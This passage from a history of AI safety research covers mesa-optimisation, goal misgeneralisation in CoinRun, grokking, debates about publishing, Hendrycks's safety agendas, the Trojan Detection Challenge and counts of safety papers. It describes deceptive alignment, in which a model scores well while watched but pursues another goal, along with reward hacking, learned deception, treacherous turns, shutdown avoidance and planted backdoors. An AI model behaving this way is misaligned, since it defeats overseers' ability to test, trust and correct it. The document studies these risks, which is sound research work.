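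Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" for the task of matching a network's own objective to its training objective. "Outer alignment" means matching the training objective to what the designers want. They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a network represents its training objective internally but optimizes for it only as a means to another end. Such a network could score very well in training even if its own objective were entirely different.

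"Risks from Learned Optimization" contained no experiments and described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as "very poorly understood". Its definition also made experiments difficult, because whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and observing its behaviour can't settle the question.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested a form of the problem that they could observe in an agent's behavior. Several of them had met through the AI Safety Camp, which also helped pay for the work. They posted a preprint in 2021, and ICML published a revised version in 2022.

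Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

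The agent still dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some influence.

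The test could not distinguish an agent that had learned to go right from one that had learned to go to the wall, so the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the two networks had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

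Other games gave similar results. When an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

The ICML version also has a formal definition, which Krueger proposed after joining the project. For each recorded path τ through a game, it compares two probabilities. One, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing one of a range of possible goals. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the system is simply following a fixed table of responses. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

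p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that paths they had constructed in a small grid world came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 99.99% for a path leading directly to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. In CoinRun, the evidence that the agent had a goal was simply its behavior.

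This definition does not require the internal search that was central to the 2019 paper. An agent with a strong habit of moving right can meet it, even if it never compares two plans. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that they chose a different term partly so it would "not depend on a notion of optimization". The definition also leaves out deceptive alignment, because it covers only agents that score badly in unfamiliar settings, and a deceptive system might score well for as long as anyone was testing it.

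The introduction still explains the motivation for the research, citing Bostrom and warning that advanced systems might seek power, deceive their operators or prevent people from shutting them down. ICML reviewers accepted the paper, which described these fears openly but tested something much more modest.

Nothing in the agent's training favoured the coin over the right-hand side, so one could argue that it did nothing wrong. The researchers largely agree, and describe the problem as training data that fits several goals. Goals generalised far better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them throughout the level.

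But these remedies work because the designers already know to separate the coin from the right-hand side. In a complicated task, they may not know which features happened to coincide during training. *CoinRun* (2023) tried to get around this with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information. The narrower idea gave other researchers a failure they could reproduce and try to fix, but it provided much less evidence about whether trained networks contain the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues had described.

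### Grokking and the arXiv moderators

Neel Nanda's work on grokking should have been easier to publish, because it was experimental from the start. Grokking is when a neural network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly learns to handle them. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 15 August, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) explained how this happened in one small network, after working out the method it used to do arithmetic.

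Nanda printed the post to a PDF and sent it to arXiv. The moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", which arXiv does not accept. He paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use, but the moderators rejected that version too, without explanation. Nanda gave up for the time being and described the experience as evidence against the idea that posting on arXiv is easy.

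One commenter blamed the formatting. The content was probably not the main problem, since the same commenter reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator who had helped organise the first ICML reliability workshop in 2016, apparently thought well of it.

By January 2023 arXiv had posted a substantially revised version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). ICLR accepted it for that year's conference, and the conference page lists an in-person talk and a "top 25%" label. That label placed it above most papers at the main conference, although the work had begun as a post too informal for a lightly moderated preprint server.

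The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 was 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got almost all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nobody had told the network about clocks, but it had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and addition as rotation. For each possible answer c to a + b, it calculates values close to

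cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then adds them up and chooses the answer with the highest total. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. The next number along scores about −2. A single slow rotation would hardly separate the two, since with k = 1 they would score 1 and 0.998.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead. When they replaced its output with a weighted sum of these cosines, its errors on new pairs fell further.

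They could then look for the same mechanism earlier in training. One measure tracked how well the network did using only the key frequencies, and another tracked how much worse it did without them. Both changed gradually well before the sudden improvement. The network first memorised the examples, then slowly built the general method while its test results were still poor. Those results jumped at the end, when weight decay, which shrinks a network's internal values during training, removed the memorised answers.

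The post's main claim was that grokking is closely related to other sudden changes during training, and it examined several small tasks. It ended with thoughts on alignment, ideas for further work and an invitation for interested readers to do that work. The conference paper focused on modular addition and on finding measures that reveal an abrupt change before it is visible. Its connection to safety was an opening example, an earlier finding that making a model 30% larger could suddenly lead to reward hacking. Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt had joined as authors.

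Nanda later wrote under the original post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, that he had found peer review tedious and regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix. But he thought the writing, ideas and experiments had become much better, mainly because of Chan, and that the conference had made the work easier to cite and seem more legitimate. Still, he thought the conference probably accounted for less than half of the work's effect in drawing people to the field, and that the work's popularity on Twitter mattered much more.

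*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. This reflects well on the grokking paper, but it also suggests that the method is hard to extend to larger models. Nanda himself thinks people overrate the paper's specific findings.

### What it takes to post a preprint

Soon after Nanda's post appeared, Jan Brauner argued on the forums that many more alignment posts belonged on arXiv. People would find them through Google Scholar and arXiv newsletters, and citations would show up in search results and attract more readers. A preprint would establish who had an idea first, and conference authors would be more comfortable citing it than a forum post. Brauner wanted this only for research that would interest people beyond LessWrong, which excluded most posts on the site.

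A former research consultant said that when summarizing evidence for government and industry, they had almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and similar databases did not list.

Brauner thought a suitable post could sometimes be ready in under an hour, although others would need reformatting. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, said submission usually took less than 15 minutes and had never caused trouble. But Holmes was talking about uploading finished papers, and people converting posts had a quite different experience.

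Issa Rice wrote a post explaining why people study the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents. The writing took less than 20 hours, not counting the reading and thinking, which Rice had mostly done for another project. Turning the post into a paper took 89 logged hours, plus another 20 to 60 from Manheim, so the conversion took at least five times as long as the writing.

Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations were valuable, but not the work of changing to a scholarly tone and adjusting LaTeX margins. Google showed no citations of the paper by the following year. The Goodhart preprint had done far better for about the same work, perhaps because other researchers could apply its categories to their own problems.

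Dan Hendrycks gave the most demanding advice. He said that, as a rule of thumb, work that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv. The site's moderators had told some professors that papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project would probably be rejected. He recommended using the standard format of a major conference and thought automatically exporting blog posts was unlikely to work. He said conceptual pieces should go mainly in the section on computers and society, and technical ones in machine learning, vision or language rather than only in the general AI section. He also warned against making the moderators "mad at us".

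This was sensible advice for keeping the moderators' goodwill, but arXiv was less strict in practice. It accepted Rice's paper, which took far fewer logged hours than the advice called for, and one by Manheim that he later called "poorly researched garbage". It rejected Nanda's analysis twice. It also rejected a series of posts by Steven Byrnes on the safety of brain-like AI, which Byrnes had paid someone to typeset. He suspected the reason was the single-column format, the casual tone, the funny pictures or the unusual mixture of subjects.

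arXiv's moderators seem to have judged these texts largely by whether they looked like papers. One forum member claimed that the moderators were hostile to AI safety and to researchers without a PhD or an institution, but Manheim had posted without an affiliation and had no such trouble. Nanda's case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the version that arXiv accepted had a new format, new content and two authors from Berkeley.

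### Publish or perish

In March 2023, Krueger went further than Brauner, arguing in a forum post called "Publish or Perish" that safety researchers outside universities should write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. He was then at Cambridge and had recently helped turn the CoinRun preprint into an ICML paper.

He described, in condensed and stylised form, several conversations with people who didn't publish. They told him publishing seemed like a lot of work when they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach. When he replied that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. He suggested they learn or hire someone, and they answered that nobody had the time, energy or motivation.

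Krueger concluded that funders might have to make their support depend on results that outsiders could read. He also suggested, more cynically, that a group protects itself by not publishing, because newcomers have to go through it and more skilled people are less likely to show that its work is wrong.

Krueger's claim about a moat against competition was the weakest part of his argument. One reply pointed out that anyone can read the forums for free, while some journals charge. Another critic thought it more likely that people found the work boring and so exaggerated the effort it took. Krueger answered that he was only describing how people avoided competition, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

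Byrnes made the strongest case for forgoing peer review. He had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and thought this was easily justified. For some people and projects, he wrote, getting results into a conference could halve the time left for working things out and explaining them to other safety researchers. The loss could be much greater if the aim of publishing there affected what they chose to study. He compared safety researchers to climate modellers, who he thought should spend most of their time on better climate models, using the technical language of their field.

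He also doubted that conferences were the best way to reach machine learning researchers. He thought a clear blog post without alignment jargon might work as well for far less effort, and that authors who needed something more formal could post to arXiv without submitting to a conference. Safety researchers in university departments would, in his view, bring the good ideas to the rest of the field anyway.

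Manheim replied that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to readers, so an author who considers only their own interests will publish too little. He added that researchers can easily mistake their work for progress when someone else has already done it, and that reviewers would quickly point this out. Byrnes had reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them directly, but Manheim thought this was unusual and that most researchers would find peer review easier.

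The grokking paper is good evidence for Krueger's view, because Nanda already had a strong result and academic standards improved it without forcing him to change the subject. The coin experiment supports Byrnes's warning about the choice of problem, since the publishable question was no longer about internal search and deception. It also fits his prediction that academics would turn ideas from forum posts into papers, but this took Krueger and others a lot of work, and there is no reason to assume that someone will do it for every useful post.

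Byrnes's figure of a half was a guess, and Rice's 89 hours were for a preprint, so neither measures the effort a conference paper takes. They do suggest that pushing every project through review would be a mistake. The effort is easiest to justify when a researcher already has an experiment or a proof, and hardest when the work is still an argument about what to look for.

Some of the benefits of academic publishing don't require a conference. A mainstream machine learning researcher complained in the discussion that work on LessWrong was often even harder to understand than academic papers, but an author can fix that in a blog post. A preprint makes the work searchable and easy to cite. Conferences also provide independent criticism and a credential, which matter most to authors without an established reputation and to readers who don't know them. Another commenter had shown forum articles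 to machine learning colleagues, who assumed there must be a reason they had never heard of the author.

Byrnes, Manheim and Krueger's critics disagreed less about preprints than about conferences. Byrnes thought arXiv was a great choice in some cases, and Manheim recommended starting there. The critic who had blamed boredom rather than moats later agreed that more forum writers should make their work publishable. This critic wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and "now we are out of time so the time is right".

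## Agendas and workshops aimed at machine learning researchers, 2021 to 2022

Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley, and three co-authors wrote a research agenda specifically for machine learning researchers, while others were converting forum posts into papers. He followed it with a newsletter, prize competitions and a NeurIPS workshop.

### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) described four areas as ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks's co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

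"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defined ML safety as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare events. Without that emphasis, the definition would cover almost any useful application.

Much of their introduction is about why researchers shouldn't wait. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Checking also takes time, and mathematicians accepted a false proof of the four colour theorem for years. Companies under pressure cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

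Robustness means coping with unusual events and with attackers. The best example from Hendrycks and colleagues is the stop sign, which a self-driving car should ignore if it is printed on a shirt, attached to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. If one sign in 1,000 were odd in some such way, and a car misread half of the odd ones and no others, it would score 99.95% on an ordinary test. They therefore want separate tests of rare and extreme cases, including simulated ones and some that people find hard.

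Monitoring means detecting hazards and helping people supervise a model. One problem here is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | stated confidence is p) = p.

If a well-calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Suppose a medical model claims 90% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnoses but gets only 700 right. A doctor who trusted it would expect 100 mistakes instead of 300 and would overrule it too rarely. Researchers had made progress on calibration for familiar data, but the paper described calibration on unfamiliar data as the greater challenge.

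The agenda lists reward hacking under alignment and calls it "proxy gaming". A reward model, like the one Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons, is a neural network and makes mistakes. Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers is bad but gets the top score. A chatbot that picks the best-scoring of n answers then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of encountering at least one such answer. That is about 1% for 10 answers, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000, so an error too rare to notice in testing can often determine the result when a system searches through enough options. The agenda treats this as a form of adversarial robustness, a connection that a panel at the 2019 ICLR workshop had also discussed, and recommends regularly testing reward functions for loopholes.

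Systemic safety, the least familiar of the four areas in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", concerns the world around the AI system. According to the paper, nuclear weapons were a reliable technology, but misunderstandings during the Cold War still brought several close calls. The paper suggests building models that forecast political and military events, so that leaders make fewer rash decisions in a crisis. Researchers could test such a model on important past events, giving it only information from before each event. The paper calls this approach speculative and warns that leaders might rely on the forecasts too much. The area also includes cybersecurity, such as using machine learning to detect intruders and repair insecure code.

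### What had changed since 2016

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was only about accidents. The 2021 agenda also covers malicious users, cyberattacks and backdoors, such as one that might make a face-recognition system admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The agenda adds that a model may have abilities its designers didn't expect, a problem that large language models had made obvious. GPT-3, for example, had learned some arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it.

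Side effects and reward hacking still appear under new names, and distributional shift is covered under robustness. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own sections. As in 2016, the paper expresses strong support for research on fairness, privacy and ethics but leaves it out of scope.

Some older worries that the 2016 paper had omitted also came back. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people, without any malice, because deception earns approval. They compare this with Volkswagen cars designed to cheat emissions tests and with simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored. They give self-preservation and power-seeking only one sentence, which cites "The Off-Switch Game".

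The tone is also more urgent. The paper concludes that "safety must now become a top priority" and points out that nobody asks engineers for "safe bridges", because people take it for granted that a bridge should be safe.

### Two sets of reasons

In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. They left existential risk implicit, hinted at it or wrote "permanent catastrophe". He thought research only about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics. In a later forum post, he wrote that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

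He then explained how each problem in the agenda related to existential risk. His explanations were often very different from those in the paper.

| Problem | Reason in the paper | Reason for safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can disguise malware to evade a detector | Powerful systems will exploit errors in the goals people give them |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need warning of hazards and new kinds of misuse | It could reveal engineered microbes, deceptive AI or rogue AI |
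| Honest outputs | Supervisors need an accurate picture of what a model knows | Honesty helps prevent a "treacherous turn", when an AI that has behaved well suddenly stops |
| Clarifying values | New situations raise new ethical questions | People might permanently lock in the wrong values |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers could take over AI systems or damage power grids | Advanced models could spread, which may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

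For proxy gaming, his whole explanation was "Obvious".

The paper also disguises the idea of a network with its own objective, which Hubinger and colleagues had called mesa-optimisation. It introduces the idea with a line from a 1977 book on how systems fail, "intrasystem goals come first", meaning that when a system breaks its main goal into smaller ones, its parts may end up serving those instead. Hendrycks said he and his co-authors used systems theory here because they expected it to convince more people.

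The reasons given in the paper can still be true. Malware detectors, for example, do need to withstand attackers. But some proposals look odd without the reasons it leaves out. The paper suggests building a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad, and readers may not see how this relates to safety unless they know that the proposal came from a worry about humanity locking in bad values.

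### An agenda about extinction

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a preprint of more than 100 pages by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), examined 29 research directions for their potential to prevent human extinction. Its abstract mentions the risk to humanity's survival in the first paragraph. Critch and Krueger knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. One reason they gave for this gap was that most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did in 2021.

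Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They also argue that if humanity goes extinct this century, people will probably have caused it. Humanity has survived natural hazards for at least 100 centuries, so Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%, for a natural extinction in the next century. Critch and Krueger call this use of the rule naive, and it does not measure the danger from AI.

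ARCHES and "Unsolved Problems" overlap more than their introductions suggest. The second direction in ARCHES is calibrated confidence reports, which address the problem of the doctor's overconfident model. Other directions in ARCHES include learning people's preferences and making systems easy to shut down. But 17 of its 29 directions concern situations with several people or several AI systems, which "Unsolved Problems" covers much less. ARCHES also discusses the possible harmful side effects of each direction.

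Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, and said that arguing for the risk was not their main goal, so they could be direct. Hendrycks wanted to reach people who might stop reading at the word "extinction".

### Turning worries into benchmarks

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate who had taken leave to work with him, set out the wider strategy in a series of forum posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety" (2022). They observed that machine learning advances when researchers have a well-defined task and an automatic way to score it, which lets them compare methods and notice small improvements. Human judgments are slower, more expensive and noisier. The first step in a new research problem is therefore to define a good metric.

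They wanted to break long-term worries into "microcosms", smaller problems that resemble the larger ones but are easier to work on. Image recognition had served this purpose for deep learning, because methods that improved it often helped with other tasks too.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS 2022 competition with $50,000 in prizes, asked contestants to work out which neural networks contained hidden behaviour designed to be hard to detect. The task addressed the worry that a model might behave well until some condition arises and then suddenly change, but contestants didn't need an opinion about superintelligence to enter.

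Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He thought alignment philosophy would not attract them and planned to "try winning them over with interesting problems" and prestige. His ML Safety Newsletter had the same purpose, and he wrote in *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* that he meant the newsletter to be "palatable" to the wider research community. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this approach mattered because many researchers regarded "safety" and "value alignment" as toxic terms, although links with robustness and reliability were making safety more respectable.

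They favoured peer review, partly because new researchers rarely hear blunt criticism anywhere else, though they recognised that conference decisions were inconsistent. In a 2014 experiment at NIPS, two committees reviewed some of the same papers, and each rejected 57% of those the other accepted. Random decisions would have produced a figure of about 77.5%.

Under the strategy, safety researchers should also avoid making AI more capable in general, and should show by measurement that they haven't. Hendrycks's own papers show that this can be awkward. When adamShimi (2021) asked LessWrong users *What are good alignment conference papers?*, Hendrycks listed 14 of his. He put only one under alignment and four under "foresight", including tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Such tests help people see what AI can do, but they also give developers something to compete on.

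### Might the benchmarks miss the hard part?

One risk of this approach is that researchers will solve the problems they can measure, while the central difficulty appears only in much more capable systems. Critch and Krueger had warned that techniques which work on today's AI but fail on stronger AI could create a "false sense of security". A forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, applies this warning to training on human ratings. The method works well on current models, but people may be unable to judge a superhuman model's work reliably.

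A benchmark usually needs known correct answers. In the Trojan competition, the organisers know which networks contain hidden behaviour because someone planted it. A network that became deceptive during ordinary training might leave different traces, and there would be no known answer to check a detector against. "Unsolved Problems" sensibly recommends planting hidden behaviour to check that detectors work, but passing that check is only a minimum requirement.

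Hendrycks and Woodside replied that their approach was meant to complement more theoretical work. They also thought that theorists had made little progress, and that new technology regularly makes old methods obsolete. Someone who cared about safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, but they could have built a lasting dataset or recruited researchers, some of whom would have been professors by then. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that asking how each project directly reduces a particular risk would overlook such indirect benefits. Hendrycks added that researchers who ignore existing risks are unlikely to act on unfamiliar ones.

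This is a good argument for building a larger field, but a weaker one about what the field will study, because researchers who join to work on benchmarks may keep working on them. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that some simplified problems, such as certain grid worlds, leave out too much. It is still difficult to decide in advance which simplifications are safe, and a high score on a simplified problem can't show whether it left out something important.

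### The 2022 NeurIPS workshop

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety took place online on 9 December 2022, about a week after the conference's in-person workshops. It covered the four areas of "Unsolved Problems", but its organisers discussed existential risk much more openly than "Unsolved Problems" had. They said that, to their knowledge, it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk.

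The workshop also offered $100,000 in prizes, according to the ML Safety Newsletter. Half was for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to catastrophic or existential risks from AI. To qualify for the second half, papers had to engage with existing arguments about these risks or with strategies for reducing them.

Splitting the prize money was a good compromise because robustness researchers could compete for a best-paper award without mentioning extinction, while those willing to discuss it had a reason to do so carefully. But the prizes make it hard to judge how much researchers' attitudes had changed, since some may have added an analysis of extinction risk mainly for the money.

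Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They studied distance-based penalties that stop a reinforcement learning agent from causing side effects while still letting it finish its task. Work on this problem dates from 2016, when Amodei and colleagues showed how the same kind of penalty might lead a robot to lock people out of an office.

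Besides the workshop, the same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised the Trojan competition and prizes of $625,000 for forecasting world events, $100,000 for recognising morally ambiguous situations and $250,000 for finding tasks that larger language models do worse. Together with the workshop prizes, that came to about $1.1 million. Forecasting had been a speculative proposal in the 2021 agenda, and within about a year it was a scored competition with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before 2023.

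### Which safety texts did researchers like?

Hendrycks had assumed that talk of extinction would put academics off. Vael Gates and Collin Burns gathered some evidence on this in a small pilot study, reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022). They asked randomly selected researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021 to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

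In the table, 1 is the best group, and texts with the same number did about equally well.

| Text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, "Frequent Arguments About Alignment" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
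| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Paul Christiano, "Current Work in AI Alignment" | 4 | Not ranked | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The favourites tended to be technical texts that machine learning researchers had written for each other. Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, whose movement had brought many people into AI safety, but did worse here. Steinhardt and Schulman, who co-wrote "Unsolved Problems", were among the preferred five.

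The order at the top and bottom is fairly consistent, but the sample is small. Assuming individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, an average over 28 people would be uncertain by a little more than half a point either way. The researchers who agreed to take part may also have been more interested in safety than those who did not, and they may have been polite about Gates's talk because Gates was running the study.

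Carlsmith and Cotra were probably the most direct about existential risk, as one commenter on the study noted. Some participants complained about a focus on existential risk or fears, while others disliked philosophical approaches, wanted to hear from AI researchers, or asked for empirical evidence. Any of these objections could explain the low ratings.

Length is the least convincing explanation for the results. Gates assigned the first 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk and the first 48 minutes of Gates's own, and the longer excerpt did much better. Good credentials in machine learning were not enough either, because Christiano had led the work on learning from human preferences and still came in the lower group. The effects of style and subject are harder to separate. Carlsmith's talk was both philosophical and explicitly about existential risk, and either could explain its poor result.

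More participants would make the averages more precise but would not solve this problem, because the eight texts differ in too many ways. A better test would use a technical and a philosophical version of one argument, each with and without the word "extinction", and randomly assign each participant one of the four.

Even then, researchers could like a text without changing their views or their research. The same commenter suggested asking how much each text had shifted people's views on existential risk, and warned that gentler introductions might persuade more researchers but lead them to work on less relevant topics.

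## How many safety papers the main conferences accept, 2019 to 2026

In 2022, the year of Hendrycks's workshop, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 48 safety papers, about 1% of their accepted papers. In 2026, ICML and ICLR alone accepted 999, or 8.3%. Most of the rise happened in only three years. Hendrycks hoped that a third of machine learning researchers would work on safety, and safety's share of papers is still far below that.

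### The three largest conferences

These figures come from a count that researchers published in July 2026. They gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covered work on misalignment and on "frontier" systems, the most capable ones. The model also scored each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.

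The researchers revised the model's instructions until the results matched their criteria. They published the instructions and the model's reasoning, so readers can look up why any paper counted.

| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Safety share | Safety papers if the 2019 share had held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 12 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 16 |
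| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 17 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 22 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 30 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 41 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 40 |

The last column shows that little of the increase came from the conferences' growth. Even without NeurIPS, they accepted about 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019. At a constant share, that would have raised the number of safety papers from 9 to about 40. The other 959 came from a roughly 25-fold rise in safety's share of accepted papers. Multiplied together, the two give the overall increase of roughly 111-fold.

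The 25-fold growth in the share of safety papers is uncertain because it depends on a count of only nine papers in 2019. If the model had found 12 that year, the growth would have been 19-fold, and if it had found six, 38-fold. The estimates for later years are much more reliable. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, and it would have reached only 136 if their share had stayed the same.

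The count excludes NeurIPS 2026 because neither its total number of accepted papers nor a count of its safety papers had been found by 5 December. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 24 September as the date for notifying authors of decisions, and NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the conference for 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

The missing papers could move the 2026 figure a little in either direction. If NeurIPS accepts 5,300 papers, about as many as it reported for 2025, and 6.1% of them are about safety, the share for the whole year would fall to 7.7%, still a record. If 10% are about safety, it would rise to 8.8%.

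### A second count, at ten venues

Silva and Oduro (2026) covered more conferences in *Whose Safety?*, adding a fourth general AI conference (AAAI), three on language technology and three on AI ethics. They analysed 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025. They left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so they may have missed some tests of model safety. To answer their main question, whether safety research deals with racism against Black people, they first had to decide which papers were safety research.

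They also used language models, in two stages. They preferred this to a keyword search because the keywords are ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term.

In the first stage, a cheap model sorted every paper into one of four classes, nearly the same four as in the July count. It was supposed to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because a later check could remove papers but not restore them. It kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

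In the second stage, a newer version of the model read each of these again, with about 4,100 words of instructions and worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how much the safety or ethics concern mattered to the paper, giving 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as the others, and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

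| Year | Papers accepted at the ten venues | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Here the number of safety papers grew 38-fold in five years. The venues themselves nearly tripled in size, and the share grew 13-fold.

The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent. Both used DeepSeek models and similar classes, and 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from the same three conferences. If these models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both counts probably contain the same mistake. Silva and Oduro do add evidence that the rise extended beyond the three largest conferences.

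### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by having a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4, label samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's real aims, though that is weaker agreement than it sounds.

If two judges each approve nine papers in ten at random, they will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

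κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 if the judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46.

That is only moderate agreement on the usual scale, and with a sample this size the true value could plausibly be from 0.30 to 0.61. Kappa for the first-stage decision was 0.89.

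Kappa can understate agreement when most papers get the same label, as they did here. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.79. One author also read the 34 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed about aims, and agreed with the main model on 29. This is reassuring, though that author had helped write the definitions. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and both models could be wrong about some of those.

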